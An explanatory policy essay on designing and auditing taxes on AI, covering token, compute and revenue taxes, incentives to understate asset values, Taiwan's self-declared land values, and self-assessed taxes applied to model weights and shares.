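Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. One tokenizer might keep "unbelievable" whole, while another splits it into three. Under a fixed tax per token, a company could cut its bill by using longer tokens. This would reduce revenue, but Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about it, since more efficient splitting would also save energy. They are more concerned that the same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another, so a fixed tax would charge some people more for the same answer.

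Bloomberg Government quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single token. Casar's reply, in The American Prospect, is that AI companies already count their usage in order to bill their largest customers. That is a fair answer for tokens that customers buy and pay for individually. It is less helpful for these cases:

- A model may write 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 300-token answer. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell whether the company has left out the other 3,000.
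- The same text can have several valid splits, so a company could bill its customer for one count and report a lower one to the tax authority.
- If rates differ between models, a company could say that a cheap model had written what an expensive one wrote.

Irwin and colleagues would ask the cloud company that runs the model to check the token count against its own records. If that failed, the authority would charge for a standard number of tokens per request, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. The standard would need to be high, because a company that used 3,500 tokens per request but was charged for 2,000 would save 43 percent of the tax by making its records impossible to check. The cloud company may also not be independent, since Google runs its own models on its own servers. Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes highly for auditability, but concede that the first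 two stages are unsolved problems and that inspections inside the system would be necessary for now.

A business can avoid the token count by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips, because then nobody sells it tokens. Casar's bill would tax a business that deploys a model this way if it does so to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Pricing those tokens might be fairly easy, since competing cloud companies often sell access to the same open models. Proving the reason for a job cut would be much harder. If an insurer installs a model and doesn't replace the 200 claims handlers who leave that year, it can say that it needed fewer handlers because it had fewer claims.

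### What the state would have to observe

| Design | What the state must observe | What it mostly leaves untaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the shares | Share registers, AI sales, and the line between AI and other business | Companies below the threshold, debt, and labs abroad |
| Percentage of AI revenue | Invoices, and prices charged to affiliates | Free services, and AI that a company uses itself |
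| Fixed amount per token | Token counts, including hidden ones | Models that businesses run themselves, and the higher worth of some tokens |
| Amount per unit of calculation | Chips and how hard they work | Calculation done abroad, and gains from more efficient models |

Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on computation may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. Data centers are harder to hide than a token count. But the country with the data center would collect the money, and a company could avoid the tax by running its models somewhere else. A tax on sales can be charged where the customer is, so a country such as Greece or Argentina could collect it without having any AI companies of its own. The unit of computation is also open to dispute, because engineers sometimes count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and sometimes as two.

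Electricity is a cruder measure, but data centers already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters. The tax would also cover servers that store photographs or process payrolls, and a data center whose chips did twice as much work with the same power would owe no more.

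Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because the customer has a copy of the invoice. Its main weakness is that it can miss a company such as Meta, which uses AI to sell more advertising and may charge nobody for the AI itself. A tax on the value of tokens could cover that use if it counted tokens a company processes for its own purposes, but Meta would have no invoices to show what those tokens were worth.

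## Values declared by the owner: Taiwan's land tax and the incentive to understate

Suppose a lab can cut its tax by $100 million by reporting a low value for its model weights. If the IRS has a 50 percent chance of correcting the value and the penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, the lab will pay $120 million half the time and nothing otherwise. It will pay $60 million on average, which is $40 million less than if it had reported the correct value.

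More generally, suppose a company understates its tax by x, the tax authority corrects this with probability p, and the penalty is a fraction s of the missing tax. The expected cost is p(1 + s)x, which is less than x whenever:

p < 1/(1 + s)

US law sets a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax for a substantial misstatement of value and 40 percent for a gross one. The penalty for civil fraud is 75 percent.

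| Penalty | Understating pays if the chance of correction is below |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 83 percent |
| 40 percent | 71 percent |
| 75 percent | 57 percent |
| 300 percent | 25 percent |
| 900 percent | 10 percent |

The IRS would have to correct most low values to deter a company that cared only about this sum. Repricing with hindsight, as in Meta's $16 billion bill, makes correction more likely. But a company can also lower its tax without changing any value, as Meta did by classifying chips as research supplies.

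### What the sum leaves out

Companies owe interest on late tax, which reduces the gain from understating. But if a bank would charge a lab 12 percent and the IRS charges 8, the unpaid tax is a cheaper loan, even if the IRS eventually collects it. A long dispute, though, brings legal fees and can damage a company's reputation with customers and officials.

A company can usually avoid the transfer pricing penalty if it reasonably chooses a recognized method, writes up its analysis by the time it files its return and hands it over within 30 days of a request. Without a penalty, the company gains on average by understating a value unless the tax authority is certain to correct it.

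The formula also assumes that the authority recovers all of the missing tax, but courts often choose a value between the two sides' figures. If a court adds back half of the missing tax and the company owes a 20 percent penalty on that half, it pays 60 percent of x in total, so it saves money by understating even if the IRS audits it every time.

Penalties are hard to apply because the taxpayer and the tax authority often honestly disagree about the right value. For transfers within a group, the 20 percent penalty can apply when the price is at most half the correct one, and the 40 percent penalty when it is at most a quarter. A separate test is based on the change in taxable income. Facebook's $6.3 billion price for its 2010 transfer to Ireland was 32 percent of the IRS's figure, low enough for the 20 percent penalty, but 81 percent of the court's figure.

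### Taiwan's declared land values

A state can instead let owners declare the value and make it risky to understate it. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China, proposed this for land in the early twentieth century. Owners would pay tax on the value they declared, and the state could buy the land at that price. An owner who declared too little would risk losing the land for less than it was worth, but declaring too much would mean overpaying tax.

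Taiwan adopted the idea in a 1954 statute. Lam and Tsui (1998), in *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture*, list its four parts as fair assessment, taxation of the declared value, optional government purchase at that value, and a public claim on later increases in value. The statute first applied in 1956, to 60 urban areas. But according to Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964), the government did not carry out the purchases because of "technical difficulties".

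In 1964 the legislature further weakened the threat of purchase. Local committees published an assessed value for each plot, and if an owner declared a value at least 20 percent below it, the government could either buy the land or tax the assessed value. Owners of 97 percent of urban land made declarations that summer.

| Value declared in 1964 | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| Above the assessed value | 0.87% |
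| Equal to the assessed value | 34.55% |
| 80 percent of the assessed value | 64.44% |
| Below 80 percent | 0.14% |

Nearly two-thirds of the declarations were at 80 percent of the assessed value, in practice the lowest figure officials would accept without asking the owner to reconsider. An owner could choose that figure without any idea of what the land would sell for. But a low first declaration increased the taxable gain when the owner later sold, which may be why a third of the declarations matched the full assessed value.

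Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, compared declared values with market prices, using data from 1954 to 1977. Most owners declared less than market value. The declared value also set the compensation if the state took the land for a public purpose such as a road, so owners who declared a low value risked being underpaid. But Chang found that the chance of a taking was much lower than the tax rate. Suppose the tax was 1.5 percent and the state took one plot in a thousand each year (an invented figure). Declaring an extra NT$1,000 would have added NT$15 to the yearly tax and only NT$1 to the expected compensation.

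Values set by officials had problems too. *Empire Building and Fiscal Illusion* (Chang 2009), a separate study of state-assessed compensation in Taiwan, found that about two-thirds of payments were too low, partly because influential landowners pressed for low assessments to reduce their taxes.

Taiwan still asks owners to declare their land's value, but the declaration now hardly matters. According to *Land Value Tax*, Kaohsiung City Government's guide for taxpayers, a declaration counts only between 80 and 120 percent of the official posted value. Owners who declare nothing are taxed on 80 percent of the posted value. After Taiwan introduced that default in 1986, the share of plots with a declaration fell from nearly all to about 1 percent. Posted values averaged only about 22 percent of normal market prices in 2010, so most owners paid tax on less than a fifth of what their land was worth.

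### When Taipei did buy

Taipei used a related power to buy 117 vacant plots between 1981 and 1983 because their owners had missed a deadline to build, not because they had declared too little. A 2026 investigation of these purchases by Taiwan's Control Yuan, a government watchdog, found that 81 percent of the land in the program was still empty before the deadline in mid-1981. The central government then ordered the city to buy whatever remained unbuilt, and by June 1983 the figure had fallen to 19 percent. Owners seem to have taken the threat seriously, though rising property prices may also have encouraged building. The deadline was easier to enforce than a rule against low declarations, because an official can tell by looking whether a plot is empty, but not what it is worth.

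The purchases also show how a state could misuse this power. The city bought only about 9 percent of the plots whose owners had missed the deadline. One belonged to the daughter of a newspaper publisher whom the authorities had forced to leave Taiwan after a political conflict. The Control Yuan found serious grounds to suspect political persecution and asked the government to review the case. The city had paid NT$14.55 million for the plot, of which more than half went to taxes, and resold it in 1987 for NT$27.66 million. Two earlier auctions had failed to find a buyer, so the first price was not necessarily half of the market value at the time.

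### Letting anyone buy

In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a similar tax for developing countries with weak tax offices, but under his version anyone could buy the property at its declared price. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) develops this into a general system of ownership. Owners would list their property in a public registry, pay a yearly tax on its declared value, and have to sell to anyone who offered that amount. Buyers looking for a bargain would spot low values, so the state would not need to.

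Suppose an owner values an asset at V and declares D, and the tax rate is t. Let F(D) be the chance that no buyer would pay D this year, so the chance of a sale is 1 − F(D). The owner chooses D to maximize:

(D − V)(1 − F(D)) − tD

Declaring one dollar more brings in an extra dollar if a sale happens, which is worth 1 − F(D) on average. It also drives away a few buyers, which costs the owner the profit of D − V on each lost sale, and it adds t to the tax. If f(D) is the rate at which buyers drop out as the price rises, the best D is where the gains and losses balance:

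1 − F(D) − (D − V)f(D) = t

When D equals V, the middle term is zero, because an owner who sells at exactly V makes no profit and so loses nothing if the buyer walks away. This leaves:

t = 1 − F(V)

So if there is a single best D, the owner declares the true value, V, when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that value. At a lower rate, an extra dollar of declared value brings in more than it costs in tax, so the owner declares more than V. At a higher rate, the owner declares less and accepts the risk of selling at a loss.

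For example, an owner values an asset at $100 million. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that a buyer appears, and that buyer is equally likely to value the asset at any amount from zero to $200 million. The chance of a sale at $100 million is therefore 10 percent a year.

| Tax rate | Declared value | Chance of a sale | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $140 million | 6 percent | $2.8 million |
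| 5 percent | $125 million | 7.5 percent | $6.3 million |
| 10 percent | $100 million | 10 percent | $10 million |
| 15 percent | $75 million | 12.5 percent | $11.3 million |

Taiwan's owners had an even stronger incentive to understate than the owner in the last row, because their chance of losing the land was close to zero. Even a tax of 1 or 2 percent was high enough to make them declare too low a value.

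Posner and Weyl propose a tax rate below the one that would lead owners to declare true values, because that higher rate would discourage investment. In their example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. A 30 percent tax would leave the owner $70,000 of the increase, too little to justify the investment, while a 10 percent tax would leave $90,000. For assets such as houses, they suggest 5 to 10 percent a year, which is below the rate at which these would ideally change hands. Owners would then declare somewhat more than the true value. This is acceptable for Posner and Weyl's main purpose, moving property to whoever can use it best, but it is a drawback for a tax authority that wants an accurate value.

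### Forced sales of model weights

Posner and Weyl exclude intellectual property from their proposal because the incentives are more complicated. A rule that let anyone buy model weights at the listed price would also be dangerous if the model could help someone design a weapon or break into computer networks. Bidders who inspected the weights before buying could leak them.

The state could approve buyers in advance, but this would weaken the incentive to declare honestly. Suppose, in the earlier example, that screening removes three-quarters of the buyers, so the chance that one appears falls from 20 to 5 percent. At a 5 percent tax rate, the owner would declare $50 million instead of $125 million. Frontier models would have few buyers even without screening, because only a handful of companies have the chips and staff to make full use of them. Those companies could also quietly agree not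 to buy each other's models.

It is also hard to decide what the buyer should get. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion to a lab that has the only copy. If a second company gets a copy, competition cuts the value to $1.5 billion for each of them. A buyer would pay at most $1.5 billion for a copy, so the lab could safely declare the $5 billion model at $1.6 billion.

A sale of exclusive ownership would avoid this, but the lab would have to delete all its own copies. An inspector could not easily prove that the lab had done so, and might also have to decide whether the lab could keep smaller models trained to imitate the one it sold.

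Declaring values separately also causes problems when assets are worth more together. Posner and Weyl give the example of a painting in three panels, worth $1 million each on their own but $10 million as a set. They would let the owner list all three as one item. A lab could similarly list its weights with the software that runs them, but the more it included, the fewer companies could afford the package.

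### An option for the state, or on shares

If the state were the only permitted buyer, weights would not go to the highest bidder. However, the state would need to know which declarations were too low, which is the problem that owner-declared values were meant to solve. Buying at random would not help. If the state bought a random 5 percent of all declared assets each year, each extra dollar declared would bring the owner 5 cents on average. With a tax below 5 percent, owners would declare as much as possible, and with a higher tax, as little as possible. The state would also have to buy often enough for owners to believe it might buy from them. The Taipei case is a reason to limit officials' choice of whom to buy from.

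An option on shares is more practical, because it leaves the weights where they are and can cover a small part of the company. Suppose a founder's stake is worth $6 billion and the founder declares $2 billion for a 5 percent wealth tax, which saves $200 million. If the state can buy a tenth of the stake at the declared price, it pays $200 million for shares worth $600 million, and the founder loses $400 million. The founder then gains on average from understating only if the chance of a purchase is below 50 percent. If the option covers half of the stake, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

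The state could also auction the option to investors, who may know more about the company than officials do. It could exclude voting rights so that the founder keeps control.

Weights that move between companies in the same group need a different version, because a wholly owned subsidiary has no outside shareholders. The state could have an option to buy a percentage of the profits from the transferred technology. At Facebook's price of $6.3 billion, a 10 percent interest in the Irish rights would have cost $630 million. That interest was worth about $2 billion by the IRS's valuation and about $780 million by the court's. The option would test the state's figure as well as the company's, because an agency that overestimated the value would lose public money.

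### Values given to lenders, insurers and investors

Companies often want a high value when they borrow. The data center near Chicago seems to be an example, with a $235 million mortgage and a tax appraisal of $21 million. A tax authority could require companies to submit any recent valuations they gave lenders, insurers or investors, and to explain any differences from the value they declare for tax.

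Those figures should not be binding, because lenders, insurers and investors each value an asset for a different purpose. In the Irish case, for example, the Tax Court considered Facebook's share valuations but declined to treat them as conclusive.

The explanation can still be useful. In the earlier example, a lab spent $2 billion on research for a model, and foreign markets accounted for 40 percent of the benefit. If the lab insured the weights for $2 billion but told the IRS that the foreign rights had cost $0.2 billion, the 40 percent share would explain a drop only to $0.8 billion. The remaining $0.6 billion would come from leaving out failed training runs, and the IRS could ask why the insurer had counted them.

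Companies might respond by giving lenders forecasts instead of values. This would only partly protect them, because an auditor can also discount a forecast to a present value.

### Agreeing on a method in advance

An advance agreement lets a company and the tax authority agree on a pricing method before either knows how profitable the asset will be. The company gets certainty, and the authority sees the company's forecasts years earlier than it would in an audit. In the United States, these agreements normally rest on stated assumptions and can be revised if those prove wrong. For model weights, the two sides could agree that the price will rise if the model stays in use for more than two years, so they wouldn't have to predict when a better one will appear.

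But agreements are voluntary, and a company that expects to pay $40 million on average after audits and penalties has little reason to sign one that costs $90 million, unless certainty is worth $50 million to it. Advance agreements therefore work best alongside a credible threat of audit. They also typically take more than three years to negotiate in the United States, which is too slow for pricing one model at a time.

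### More specialist staff

Hiring economists, engineers and appraisers would raise both the chance of correction and the share of the missing tax that the IRS recovers. Instead, the IRS has lost staff and funding. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's workforce had fallen from about 102,000 to fewer than 76,000 since January. The number of revenue agents, who conduct audits, fell by more than a quarter. Congress has also taken back more than $40 billion of the roughly $80 billion in extra funding it gave the IRS in 2022.

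These totals cover the whole agency, so they are only rough evidence about its ability to value technology. The IRS still sent Meta its $16 billion bill in September 2025, after most of the cuts. But a large case can occupy specialists for a decade, and a company that sees the IRS struggling with a few of them may reasonably expect it to start fewer new ones.

Specialists would cost little compared with the tax at stake. A hundred of them at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $40 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of Meta's bill. Finding them may be harder, because people who can judge how long a model will stay competitive can usually earn more at an AI lab.
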